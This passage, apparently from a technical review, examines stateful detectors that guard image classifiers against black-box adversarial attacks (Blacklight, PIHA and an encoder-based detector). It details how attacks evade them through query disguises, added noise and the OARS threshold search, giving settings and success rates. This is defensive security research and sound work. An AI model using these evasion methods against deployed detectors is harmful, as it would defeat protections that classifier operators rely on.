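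Encoders don't have to be as slow as that comparison suggests. AdvQDet can search a store of the same size in a few milliseconds on a graphics card, although its search time grows with the store. Hashing also takes more storage, with 50 × 32 = 1,600 bytes per fingerprint compared with about 1,000 for an AdvQDet vector.

### Results on unmodified attacks

The final version of the Blacklight paper, from 2022, reports tests of eight attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. All the attacks were targeted and could use up to 100,000 queries. The perturbation budget was 0.05, except for ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, which needed 0.1 to work. Li and colleagues made 1,000 attempts with each attack on each dataset, or 500 on ImageNet. Blacklight detected every attempt, and when it refused the matching queries, no attempt succeeded.

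| Attack | Success on CIFAR-10 with no defence | Average queries to first match, four collections | Detection coverage, four collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 100% | 2 | 98.3–99.5% |
| NES, labels only | 89% | 2–3 | 98.0–99.0% |
| ECO | 89% | 2 | 99.4–100% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 5–7 | 97.1–98.7% |
| QEBA | 99% | 6–8 | 96.9–99.5% |
| Policy-Driven | 100% | 5–8 | 97.3–99.1% |
| SurFree | 100% | 7–8 | 96.8–98.3% |
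| Boundary | 95% | 18–42 | 64.2–95.1% |

The Policy-Driven attack is a variant of HopSkipJump that uses a neural network to suggest search directions. The 2020 version of the paper tested only five attacks, with a tenth as many attempts, and the results were similar. For every attack except the Boundary Attack, the first match came within 2 to 7 queries and coverage was above 95%. The Boundary Attack's first match came within 19 to 48 queries.

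The zero success rate is most impressive on CIFAR-10, where every attack succeeded at least 89% of the time without a defence. It means less in some of the other tests, because label-only NES succeeded in only 1% of attempts on MNIST and 20% on ImageNet even without a detector.

The first two queries of NES and ECO are similar enough for their fingerprints to match. HopSkipJump and related attacks go undetected a little longer, probably because they start with a binary search between two different photographs. If a typical pixel differs by 80 brightness steps between the two, six halvings reduce the difference to 1.25 steps, which is about where fingerprints start to match.

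The Boundary Attack approaches the original image slowly, so its early queries are further apart. Blacklight missed more than a third of its queries on three of the four datasets, but the attack never succeeded. When Li and colleagues raised the limit to a million queries, the success rate stayed at zero, even though Blacklight detected only 69.7% of the queries on CIFAR-10. If it missed the same share when it was refusing matches, the attacker received about 300,000 answers, many times the 6,082 queries that a successful attack needed on average with no defence. The attacker probably received those answers early in the search, when the queries were widely spaced, and was refused when trying to close in on the original image. The share of queries detected is therefore an incomplete guide to whether an attack will succeed, because the outcome also depends on which queries the detector refuses.

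Other researchers have largely confirmed these results. Feng and colleagues found that unmodified attacks failed against Blacklight. Wang and colleagues' first-match figures for ImageNet are similar, except that the Boundary Attack made far more queries before its first match than the 42 Li and colleagues measured.

Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight against Sparse-RS, which searches for a universal patch, a small pattern that causes errors when pasted onto many different images. Blacklight made its first match after 8 to 14 queries on average and flagged at least 97.6% of the attack's queries. Because few query-based attacks of this type exist, Li and colleagues say Blacklight needs further testing against them.

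### Does a successful attack have to contain similar queries?

Blacklight can catch only attacks that send near-copies of earlier queries, so its value against future attacks depends on whether attackers can avoid sending them. In 2020, Li and colleagues called the similarity of attack queries a "fundamental invariant" of black-box attacks. They argued that because the attacker's budget requires the adversarial example to lie within ε of the original image, the attacker must submit at least two queries that are close together.

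That conclusion does not follow. The condition ‖xₙ − x₀‖ ≤ ε limits only the finished example xₙ, not the queries before it, and the attacker need not send the original image x₀ at all. Queries within the budget must be fairly close together, but an attack could send just one of them, at the end. Even two queries within the budget may have different fingerprints, as the window counts show.

A simple classifier provides a counterexample. Suppose a model computes its score by multiplying each of the 3,072 pixel values by a fixed weight and adding the results to a constant. An attacker who sees the scores for 3,073 suitably varied photographs can solve a system of linear equations to recover every weight, then work out an adversarial example offline and submit it once. None of the photographs has to resemble another. Neural networks are far more complicated, but transfer attacks that train a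 surrogate on the target's answers use the same idea.

In the 2022 version, Li and colleagues make the weaker argument that the attacks inevitably produce some very similar queries because they use iterative optimisation, in which each query builds on the answers to earlier ones. They checked this on eight attacks. They concede in the conclusion that Blacklight is "not future-proof", because a new attack that avoided similar queries would evade it.

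To imitate attacks that need far fewer queries, Li and colleagues took evenly spaced samples from real attack sequences. With 50 queries per sample, Blacklight detected 89% of the samples from the Boundary Attack and all of those from the other attacks. With 10 queries, it detected 91% to 100% of the samples from HopSkipJump, ECO and score-based NES, but only 48% of those from the Boundary Attack and 31% of those from label-only NES. They explain that the last two attacks jump between the original image and one from the target class, so a small sample may contain no two similar queries.

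They also simulated an attacker with perfect gradients who sent one query per step. With PGD, the attacker needed 3.1 queries on average, and Blacklight detected 81% of attempts. With a slower white-box method, the attacker needed 6.3 queries, and Blacklight detected every attempt. No real black-box attack gets such good information from its queries, but the missed attempts show that a short sequence of queries can succeed without containing a match.

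A larger budget has a similar effect, since the attack can stop while its queries are still far apart. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight detected every attack at a budget of 0.1. At 0.15 it detected 75% of Boundary attacks and 55% of HopSkipJump attacks, and at 0.2 it detected 40% of each. These budgets allow very large changes, however. By the normalised ℓ2 measure that both attacks use, the average change at 0.2 can be about 51 brightness steps per value.

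The best evidence for Li and colleagues' position comes from tests of attackers who knew the quantisation step and window settings and altered their queries so that no two shared a hash. In the 2020 version, Li and colleagues called this impractical because the added changes exceeded the perturbation budget after 23 queries, but they were again wrongly applying the budget to intermediate queries. In the 2022 test, they let the attacker exceed it. The queries evaded detection, but the attacks still failed after 100,000 queries because the model's answers for such heavily altered images gave too little information about its behaviour near the original.

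An attacker can avoid detection by spacing queries far apart, but such queries reveal little about which direction to move in. Whether some spacing both evades detection and reveals enough depends on the model, the attack and the detector. Feng and colleagues later found such spacings with OARS, and their best attacks raised the success rate against Blacklight from near zero to almost 100% on several datasets.

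### PIHA's perceptual hash

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) describes a detector that resembles Blacklight in most respects. It keeps one store for all accounts, compares each query with its nearest stored neighbour and refuses to answer if the two are too similar. Unlike Blacklight, it uses a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when the image's appearance changes slightly.

PIHA first applies a low-pass filter, which slightly blurs the image and removes fine noise. It then converts the image from RGB to HSV or YCbCr, which separate brightness from colour. Finally, it divides the image into blocks and computes the hash from local binary patterns, a standard way of describing texture.

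A local binary pattern records whether each of a pixel's eight neighbours is at least as bright as the pixel itself. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 and its neighbours, read clockwise, have brightness 90, 105, 110, 100, 80, 70, 95 and 120. The pattern is 01110001, with a 1 for each neighbour at least as bright as the pixel and a 0 for each darker one. PIHA compares two hashes by their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which their bits differ.

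The two detectors therefore respond very differently to the same edit. Adding 10 to every pixel value leaves the pattern 01110001 unchanged, because each neighbour is still brighter or darker than the centre, but it changes about 99% of Blacklight's window hashes. Each Blacklight hash shows only whether two windows match exactly, not how similar they are, so the detector measures similarity only by counting exact matches.

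Local binary patterns have the opposite weakness. In a smooth area where neighbouring pixels are almost equally bright, a tiny change can reverse many comparisons. The low-pass filter reduces this problem but may not remove it. This weakness might help explain why NES did better against PIHA than against Blacklight on face photographs, which often contain large smooth areas.

Li and colleagues had rejected perceptual hashes for Blacklight because they match too many ordinary images. Such hashes are usually used to recognise a known picture after someone has altered it, for example to find copyrighted material or images of child abuse. A hash that tolerates large alterations may also match two frames of the same video or two photographs of the same object. Li and colleagues tried dhash, a simple perceptual hash that records whether brightness rises or falls between adjacent pixels of a shrunken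 image. It wrongly flagged over 10% of ordinary photographs from Flickr and 67% of video frames, while Blacklight flagged under 2% of either. PIHA keeps more detail than dhash and may do better, so the dhash result doesn't show how often PIHA flags ordinary users.

Perceptual hashes may also reveal information about the stored images. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes earlier studies in which classifiers identified the type of object in a picture from its NeuralHash, a perceptual hash developed by Apple. Another study found that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash, resisted this kind of attack, so the risk depends on the design. Blacklight's salted SHA-3 hashes are much harder to analyse because similar windows produce unrelated strings.

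## Attacks that disguise each query

Both kinds of detector look for queries that resemble earlier ones, so an attacker who knows about the detector can try to make each query look unrelated to the rest. Chen, Carlini and Wagner called this strategy query blinding and tested it against their own detector. They took the name from blind signatures, a cryptographic technique that lets someone get a message signed without showing it to the signer.

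### Blinding and revealing

Suppose an attacker wants to know f(x), the model's answer for image x, without sending x. A blinding function b uses random numbers r to turn x into one or more altered images, each at least a chosen distance ρ from x. A revealing function g then estimates f(x) from the model's answers for the altered images:

$$\{x'_0,\dots,x'_n\} = b(x;r), \qquad \lVert x'_i - x\rVert \ge \rho, \qquad f(x) \approx g\big(f(x'_0),\dots,f(x'_n)\big)$$

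The alterations have to be random. If an attacker brightened every query by the same amount, the queries would stay as close to one another as before.

In most of the 2019 tests, the blinding function produced a single altered image, and the attacker used the model's answer for that image as the answer for x. This works well for labels, since a slightly brighter photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but less well for the small differences in probability that attacks depend on. A stronger disguise hides the query better but makes the answer less informative. In the earlier NES example, two probes had probabilities of 0.0312 and 0.0308. If a disguise randomly moved each probability by about 0.01, the attacker would need over a thousand repeats to reduce the error to the size of that difference, and each repeat would give the detector another query to check.

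### Disguising NES with simple edits

Chen, Carlini and Wagner tried disguising queries with the same eight edits they had used to train the encoder, such as rotation and changes of contrast. The label-only version of NES already sends noisy copies of each probe, so they replaced the noise with the edits, which added no queries. They also cut the number of copies per probe from 50 to 2.

The strength of each edit was set so that it moved the image by an average ℓ2 distance of 2.32. Increasing the radius of NES's sampling noise from 0.001 to 0.064 gives the same distance, and NES still succeeded reasonably often at that radius when allowed up to 5 million queries.

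Changing the brightness worked best, with a success rate of 55% and an average of 264 detections. Scaling all pixel values succeeded 27% of the time and changing the contrast 23%. Rotating, cropping and shifting the image succeeded in 4% to 7% of attempts, and adding either kind of random noise succeeded in 1% or none.

The detector still fired about once every 51 queries during the brightness attack, as often as its rule allows, so the drop from 6,377 detections for unmodified NES to 264 is not evidence that the disguise worked. Detections fell because the attack made fewer queries. Using 2 copies per probe instead of 50 would by itself cut the average number of queries from 325,200 to about 13,000, and the brightness attack used 13,500.

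### Learning a disguise

An auto-encoder is a neural network that normally learns to reproduce its input. Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained a randomised one, α(x; r), to produce versions of an image that differ a lot from each other but keep the same label. The training loss was

$$\ell(x) = H\big(f(\alpha(x;r)),\,f(x)\big) - c\,\min\big(\lVert \alpha(x;r_1)-\alpha(x;r_2)\rVert_2^2,\; d^2\big)$$

The first term, H, is the cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier's answer for the altered image moves away from its answer for the original. The second term rewards distance between two random versions of the same image, up to a limit d. The constant c balances the two terms and was 1 in the experiments. Since the attacker doesn't have the target model, a separate classifier trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data stood in for f.

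The attack uses d = 10 because that value fooled the detector best among those tried from 2 to 20. A real attacker would lose accounts running that comparison.

### Choosing queries that don't resemble each other

Even a good disguise sometimes produces two similar images by chance, and this happens more often as the number of queries grows. The risk is especially high with simple edits because they have few settings to vary. If an attacker shifts the brightness by up to 0.2 either way, all the copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie along a line about 22 units long in ℓ2 distance. At most five of them can be more than 5.069 from each other, which is the threshold used by the version of the detector that compares pixels.

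The attacker can reduce the problem by checking queries before sending them. The simplest method is greedy. The attacker generates a disguised image, compares it with the ones already sent, and tries again if it is too close to any of them. But this can allow fewer queries than possible. If image B is close to both A and C, while A and C are far apart, sending B first rules out both A and C, whereas skipping B lets the attacker send both.

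Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore generate a large pool of candidates in advance and draw a graph whose nodes are the candidates, with a line between any two that are too similar. The attacker wants the largest set of nodes with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. Finding it exactly is impractical for large graphs, but simple approximate methods gave sets about twice as large as the greedy method did. The attacker has to measure similarity by pixel distance because the encoder is secret, but this still reduced the number of detections.

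### What the encoder added

Chen, Carlini and Wagner also tested stronger edits, with an average distance of 5.10 and NES probes ten times further apart. The table compares their full detector with the version that measures pixel distance. The fourth column gives the most detections that the 51-query rule allows.

| Disguise for NES | Success | Average queries | Queries ÷ 51 | Detections, encoder | Detections, pixels |
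|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 55% | 13,500 | 265 | 264 | 263 |
| Scaling, mild | 27% | 12,600 | 247 | 246 | 246 |
| Contrast, mild | 23% | 11,200 | 220 | 219 | 219 |
| Brightness, strong | 43% | 24,500 | 480 | 481 | 60 |
| Scaling, strong | 42% | 25,700 | 504 | 504 | 88 |
| Contrast, strong | 37% | 19,100 | 375 | 375 | 85 |
| Auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 263 | 97 | 12 |

The mild edits were well within the pixel detector's threshold, so using the encoder made no difference. Against the strong edits, the encoder kept the detector firing at its maximum rate, and the slower attacks gave the detector more chances to fire.

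The auto-encoder was the only disguise in the table that reduced the rate of detection, and the only one that the similarity encoder had not been trained on. The detector that uses the similarity encoder fired 97 times out of a possible 263. That is still eight times as often as the pixel detector, but the comparison favours the similarity encoder because the auto-encoder was trained to increase pixel distance. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest that an attacker could do better by training the auto-encoder to fool a substitute similarity encoder.

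Disguises worked less well for the Boundary Attack. Random brightness changes cut its success rate from 100% to 2% because they distorted the record of successful steps that the attack uses to set its step size. The steps shrank until the attack stalled. With the auto-encoder, the attack succeeded 61% of the time and triggered 240 detections, compared with 288 for the undisguised attack.

### A surrogate trained on distant queries

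An attacker can avoid sending closely spaced queries rather than disguise them. In Chen, Carlini and Wagner's hybrid attack, the attacker sends 8,192 heavily altered versions of the original image, spaced so that the encoder should usually treat them as different pictures. The attacker also creates versions very close to the original but doesn't send them, and assumes they have the original's label. The attacker then trains a small surrogate model on both sets and runs a white-box attack on it to produce the adversarial example.

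The attack succeeded 14% of the time and triggered 82 detections, about half the maximum for that many queries. It looks slightly stealthier than the auto-encoder attack, but an attacker would lose 82 accounts per attempt, successful or not, and so nearly 600 per success. The test also favored the attacker, who aimed only for the next most likely label, because the targeted version failed, and already knew the best spacing for the queries. Against a classifier trained on adversarial examples from other models, the success rate fell to 5%.

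### Why Blacklight looked robust

Li and colleagues tested similar disguises against Blacklight in the 2020 version of their paper. They added Gaussian noise to every query on CIFAR-10 and ran each attack 20 times at each noise level. The table gives success rates for three of the attacks. The detector evidently recorded matches in these tests without stopping the attacks.

| Standard deviation of noise | NES, scores | HopSkipJump | Boundary |
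|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.0005 | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 60% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.005 | 15% | 5% | 85% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 5% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Blacklight detected every successful attack, including those that shifted, rotated or zoomed the image. Some of these edits barely hindered the attacker. For example, NES succeeded in all 20 attempts with shifts of up to 10%. But if shifts are in whole pixels, a 32×32-pixel image has only 49 possible positions within that range, so a long attack must reuse the same positions many times.

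Li and colleagues also tried larger steps, but Blacklight still detected every attack. They raised the learning rate of NES more than a thousandfold, until the attack stopped working, and that of HopSkipJump up to a millionfold, which reduced its success rate to 15%. They concluded that changes large enough to hide the queries also prevent the attack from converging.

The tests were easier for the detector than they appear, because a single match anywhere in an attack counted as a detection. With noise of 0.01, about three-quarters of the windows differ between two noisy copies of the same image. Under the formula for match probability, such a pair has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching. But an attack with thousands of queries contains millions of pairs, so at least one match is almost certain. If the operator refused only the queries that matched, the attacker might still receive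 most of the answers. The noise results therefore don't show that Blacklight would have stopped the Boundary Attack, which succeeded 45% of the time at that noise level.

The table also shows that attacks differ widely in how much noise they tolerate. HopSkipJump's probes are very close together near the end of an attack, so even noise of 0.0005 spoils most attempts. The Boundary Attack takes larger steps and tolerates at least ten times as much. An attack that relied on even larger differences between queries might tolerate enough noise to avoid matches altogether.

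### One random change in every window

When Li and colleagues altered pixel values so that no two queries shared a hash, the accumulated changes exceeded the perturbation budget after 23 queries. When they allowed up to 25 shared hashes, the most that Blacklight tolerates, the changes still exceeded the budget after 533 queries.

A simpler version avoids this build-up. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, divide the image into blocks the size of Blacklight's window. For each query, they pick one value in each block at random and move it up or down, also at random, by a full quantisation step. Each block has 20 values that can move in either direction, so two queries change it in the same way only one time in 40. The queries' fingerprints should therefore share far fewer than the 26 hashes needed for a match, and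 the attacker doesn't have to keep track of earlier queries.

On CIFAR-10 this means changing 153 of the 3,072 values by 50 brightness steps each. This far exceeds the usual ℓ∞ budget, but the root-mean-square change is about 11 steps, within the usual normalised ℓ2 budget of about 13.

Lee and colleagues added these changes to the Boundary Attack and produced an adversarial example without triggering Blacklight at its recommended settings. They say an attacker can find the window size and quantisation step by trial and error. However, they show only one example and give no success rate, and a similar idea failed in Li and colleagues' 2022 test.

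### Editing frequencies instead of pixels

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, with slow waves for large smooth areas and fast ones for fine texture. Changing one wave alters pixel values across the whole area it covers, and Blacklight handles such widespread changes worst.

*F-Mixup*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, introduced a black-box attack that works on image frequencies and exploits differences between human vision and convolutional networks. The same researchers later proposed a version for evading Blacklight. When Lee and colleagues combined that version with HopSkipJump, Blacklight's default settings still flagged 87% of the queries on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet, compared with 100% and 98% for HopSkipJump alone. They tested only the first 50 queries of 20 attacks on each dataset and didn't measure whether the answers to the unflagged queries were enough for the attack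 to succeed. Still, their results suggest the disguise hides only a small share of the queries.

*A Few Seconds Can Change Everything* presents FastDrop, an attack that removes frequency information from the image instead of adding noise. It moves away from the original in large steps and needs only a few queries. The paper reports that FastDrop evades the best defence then available. Large steps and a short query history both make a match less likely, so the frequency edits may not be the only reason it evades detection.

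### Random noise that the attack can tolerate

Two later attacks evaded Blacklight completely by adding randomness to their queries. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) searches for a distribution of noisy images that are guaranteed to fool the model with at least a given probability. Blacklight flagged none of the attack's queries in any setting, although it detected most existing attacks every time. Lee and colleagues object that stateful detectors would probably flag the many similar inputs the attacker has to send to find the distribution. That may be true of other detectors, but it doesn't fit the result for Blacklight.

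*Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, a hard-label attack that extends the search used by ADBA. Each query moves every pixel value up or down by the same distance r, and the attacker searches for the pattern of ups and downs that changes the label at the smallest r. The starting pattern comes from an analysis of the frequencies to which classifiers are most sensitive, so it requires no queries. The search then flips whole patches of the pattern. Against an undefended ImageNet classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on up to 55% of images within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for ADBA.

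To evade Blacklight, Liu and colleagues add Gaussian noise ξ to the pattern d, so that each query becomes

$$x' = x + r\,\mathrm{clip}(d+\xi,\,-1,\,1)$$

The clipping keeps every change within r, so the noise doesn't use up any of the perturbation budget. In tests on ImageNet, Blacklight detected none of these attacks. It detected 95% of attempts with one version of a competing attack called Bounce, and every attempt with the other competing attacks, including HopSkipJump and ADBA. For the attacks it detected, the average first match came between the second and eleventh query.

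The randomness comes from this added noise, and the search itself is quite orderly. ADBA uses a similar search without the noise, and Blacklight caught it on the second query, so the noise probably accounts for most of the evasion. The noise can be small. On ImageNet, where each of Blacklight's windows covers 50 values, randomly changing every value by 1.5 brightness steps, less than an eighth of the 13-step budget, alters about five-sixths of the windows.

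The attack can tolerate such noise because each query tests whether moving every pixel value by r changes the label, rather than measuring a tiny slope. Noise much smaller than r often won't change the result. Li and colleagues concluded that hiding the queries ruins the attack, which is true for HopSkipJump and NES but not for an attack that makes such coarse comparisons.

Adding noise seems to make DPAttack less effective. With noise, it succeeded on 33% to 35% of images within 100 queries and 40% to 44% within 500. In the main ImageNet test, without noise or a detector, it succeeded on 62% to 66% within 100 queries and 90% to 92% within 500, although classifiers differ in how easily they are fooled. The competing attacks ran without added noise, so the comparison doesn't show whether ADBA could also evade Blacklight by adding noise.

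The same noise would probably help less against AdvQDet. Its encoder was trained on adversarial changes of up to 8 brightness steps per value, so evading it may take more noise than the attack can tolerate. An attacker who doesn't know how much noise is needed can try to estimate it from which queries the detector rejects, as OARS does.

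## Attacks that learn the match threshold from refusals

Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS) is a strategy that uses a detector's refusals to find how far apart queries must be. Its "adapt" part searches for the smallest spacing that avoids most refusals, and its "resample" part replaces the queries that the detector still refuses.

OARS grew out of a simpler finding. In the first version of *Investigating Stateful Defenses Against Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) ran the NES attack with a different noise size σ, which controls the spacing between queries. A CIFAR-10 classifier behind Blacklight labelled 91.7% of images correctly without an attack, 82.2% after an attack with the usual σ of 0.001, and only 6.4% after one with σ = 0.01. The larger σ was a guess that happened to work, so OARS was designed to search for a suitable spacing.

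### What a refusal gives away

Blacklight and PIHA apply the same threshold to every query. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the weakness that OARS exploits. Each answer or refusal reveals a little about the threshold, so the attacker can look for the most similar queries that still get an answer.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector measures similarity, because the search only counts how often the detector refuses queries at a given spacing. Blacklight's secret salts hide which pixel changes will alter a hash, but the search doesn't need that information. The same procedure works on detectors with quite different feature extractors.

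Each test of Blacklight or PIHA uses only one query, whereas a test of the 2019 detector can lose the attacker an account. An operator could return a misleading answer instead of refusing the query, which would make the search for the threshold harder.

### The search for a spacing

In the first version of the method, the attacker starts with a range of possible noise sizes, from σ = 0.001 to σ = 0.5, and repeats these steps:

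1. Take the midpoint of the range as the trial σ.
2. Send 20 noisy copies of the image, each made by adding σ times a fresh pattern of Gaussian noise.
3. If the detector refuses two or more of the 20, the spacing is too small, so make the trial σ the new lower end of the range.
4. Otherwise, record the trial σ as the best so far and make it the new upper end.

Suppose the detector refuses too many copies whenever σ is below 0.02. The first four trials, at about 0.25, 0.13, 0.06 and 0.03, all pass. The fifth, at 0.017, fails, and the sixth, at 0.024, passes. After ten trials the range is less than 0.0005 wide. The whole search takes 10 × 20 = 200 queries.

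Twenty copies give only a rough estimate of the refusal rate. If the detector refused 20% of queries at some spacing, that spacing would still pass the test about 7% of the time. The final version of the method is stricter for NES. It tolerates no refusals among the 20 copies on CIFAR-10 and a refusal rate of 5% on ImageNet. Some refusals will still occur during the attack, and the attacker responds by resampling.

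The attacker also has to choose the ends of the range. Feng and colleagues chose them by watching how the attack behaved on one or two images. This took about ten short trials and 1,000 queries for each combination of attack and dataset. They then used the same settings against every detector.

### Changes to the three steps of an attack

OARS changes each step of an attack differently. For gradient estimation, NES uses the σ found by the search. If the detector refuses a probe, the attacker draws a new noise pattern and tries again. The gradient estimate doesn't depend on any particular pattern, so a replacement works as well as the original.

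When the attack moves the image, the new point may also be too close to an earlier query. The first version of the method doubles the step size η after several refusals in a row and halves it when there are none. The final version can use another 200 queries to run a second binary search, over step sizes. On CIFAR-10, the NES step is fixed at 0.1, twice the perturbation budget. Clipping then puts every pixel value at one edge of its allowed range, so each step is large.

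Many hard-label attacks also run a binary search for the decision boundary. An attacker facing a detector has to stop this search before the queries get too close to each other, and accept a less exact estimate of the boundary's position.

The Boundary Attack can use refusals without a separate search because it already adjusts its step sizes. Feng and colleagues treat a refused query as having kept the wrong label, which makes the attack take larger sideways steps. If the detector refuses every move towards the original image, the attack skips that stage and continues from its best sideways step.

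The search takes up a larger share of an attack's queries when the attack is short. For SurFree, Feng and colleagues shorten the search to five steps of 20 samples each, but those 100 queries are still about two-thirds of the 149 that the modified attack needed on average against Blacklight on CIFAR-10.

### Why the gradient estimate survives wider spacing

A gradient describes the model only near one point, but NES turns out to have a lot of room to spare. For one mirrored pair of probes, the measured slope is

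$$\frac{P(x+\sigma u)-P(x-\sigma u)}{2\sigma} = u\cdot\nabla P(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{6}\,D^3P(x)[u,u,u] + \dots$$

The first term on the right is the true slope along the noise pattern u. The next term is the leading error, which depends on the third derivative of P, D³P. The second derivative cancels because the two probes lie on opposite sides of x. Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies the leading error by 100, but this does little harm if the error was tiny at 0.001.

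NES also has a much larger source of error because it measures the slope along only a few directions. With 64 random patterns in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is at most about √(64/3,072), or 0.14, compared with 1 for a perfect estimate. NES still works because many such estimates, taken one after another, move the image the right way on average. A little extra error from wider spacing makes these estimates only slightly worse.

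Feng and colleagues measured the effect by running NES at fixed spacings against Blacklight, with 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. Each attack could make about 13,000 queries and change an image by at most 0.05 in ℓ∞ norm. The table shows how many images the classifier still labelled correctly and what share of queries matched in successful attacks.

| Noise size σ | CIFAR-10: still correct | CIFAR-10: queries matched | ImageNet: still correct | ImageNet: queries matched |
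|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.7% | – | 78.3% | – |
| 0.001 | 82.2% | 95.6% | 73.0% | 95.6% |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 89.4% | 23.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 6.4% | 2.4% | 28.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 6.8% | 0.6% | 50.0% | 0.9% |

The detector stops detecting the attack fairly abruptly as σ increases, between 0.005 and 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.001 and 0.005 on ImageNet. This follows from Blacklight's design, in which fingerprints almost never match once about 70% of the windows differ. With the default CIFAR-10 settings, two NES probes differ in that many windows at a σ of about 0.009. ImageNet's longer windows are easier to alter, so the corresponding σ is about 0.0035.

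The ImageNet column also shows that spacing queries too widely makes the attack less successful. The attack was most successful at a σ of 0.005 and much less so at 0.05, even though the detector matched hardly any queries at either spacing. OARS therefore looks for the smallest spacing that evades detection. On CIFAR-10, the attack was almost as successful at 0.05 as at 0.01, so the attacker had a wide range to choose from.

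Hooda and colleagues found the same trade-off when they measured detection and attack progress together. For any given false positive rate, wider noise made Blacklight and PIHA detect fewer queries, but the resulting gradient estimate also raised the classifier's loss by less. Their measurements are better evidence for the second effect than the theorem they offer to explain it. That theorem, which also appears in the first version of the OARS paper, doesn't hold. It implies that a measured gradient will almost certainly have about the same length as the true one, but with 64 probes and a spacing of 0.01, the quantity in the theorem is typically only 8% of that length. The theorem also ignores curvature, without which spacing wouldn't matter.

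Close spacing may not be the best choice even when there is no detector. In tests by Wang and colleagues on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, ordinary NES needed 15,145 queries on average and the OARS version 969. Other settings probably differed too, including the step size, so wider spacing may not explain the whole gap.

### Results against Blacklight and PIHA

Feng and colleagues applied OARS to six attacks and tested them on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a collection of face photographs. They used 100 images for each test, a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 100,000 queries.

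The attack success rates in the table are from *Query Provenance Analysis*. Nearly all are identical to those of Feng and colleagues, so they are probably the same measurements rather than an independent check.

| Attack with OARS | CIFAR-10, Blacklight | CIFAR-10, PIHA | ImageNet, Blacklight | ImageNet, PIHA | CelebA-HQ, Blacklight | CelebA-HQ, PIHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 83% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
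| Square | 93% | 99% | 84% | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 76% | 50% | 91% | 77% | 90% |
| QEBA | 98% | 95% | 50% | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| SurFree | 81% | 67% | 93% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Boundary | 98% | 90% | 38% | 46% | 73% | 70% |

The success rate of NES against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to 99%. The attack used about 1,540 queries on average, less than twice the roughly 900 it used on an undefended model. The extra 640 queries are roughly the number used by three searches.

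A larger test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gave similar results against Blacklight. Success rates ranged from 83% for SurFree to 99% for the Boundary Attack. Square needed 206 queries on average, NES 1,585 and the Boundary Attack 2,819.

Blacklight held up best on ImageNet, where HopSkipJump and QEBA succeeded half the time and the Boundary Attack 38% of the time. All three attacks receive only labels from the classifier. A query gives them information only if its label is uncertain in advance, so they have to query close to the decision boundary, and they can't locate that boundary precisely while keeping their queries far enough apart to avoid detection. This can't be the whole explanation, because HopSkipJump and QEBA succeeded more than 90% of the time against PIHA on the same dataset.

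*Query Provenance Analysis* adds results for MNIST, with a budget of 0.1. NES with OARS succeeded against Blacklight only 2% of the time, while the other five attacks succeeded 55% to 87%.

### Two other groups' results

Wang and colleagues ran OARS separately, and their results mostly agree with the original. On CIFAR-10, every attack succeeded at least 92% of the time against Blacklight. On ImageNet, the Boundary Attack succeeded 37% of the time, almost exactly as before, so that weakness seems real. HopSkipJump succeeded 93% of the time, up from 50%, and QEBA reached 73%. HopSkipJump's original 50% was therefore probably due more to the attack's settings than to Blacklight. Against PIHA on ImageNet, the success rate of NES fell from 92% to 55%.

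Lee and colleagues got much weaker results from OARS. Against Blacklight, HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack never succeeded on CIFAR-10, and they succeeded 35% and 55% of the time, respectively, on ImageNet. The test used only 20 images from each dataset, but an attack with a true success rate above 80% would almost never fail on all 20.

Lee and colleagues report that even without a detector, HopSkipJump needed 20,000 to 24,000 queries in this test and the Boundary Attack needed 30,000 to 35,000. They stopped each attempt at 50,000 queries, so if a detector doubled the queries an attack needed, the attack would often have run out. The successful Boundary attacks on ImageNet took 41,073 queries on average, close to the limit. In the 1,000-image test by Feng and colleagues, the same attack with OARS took 2,819 queries on CIFAR-10, so the two groups must have set it up very differently.

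Apparently, the searches found a query spacing that got past Blacklight, but the attacks could not make enough progress with it. For the Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10, OARS settled on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 brightness steps (about 0.016 on the 0–1 scale), which is a little above the point where Blacklight's fingerprints should stop matching.

### How much each part contributes

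The increase from 0% to 99% overstates how much the search adds. In the tests that gave 0%, each unmodified attack stopped at its first match, whereas OARS attacks continue after a refusal. In the first version of the paper, unmodified NES also continued after refusals, and it fooled the classifier on about 10% of the CIFAR-10 images and 7% of the ImageNet images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

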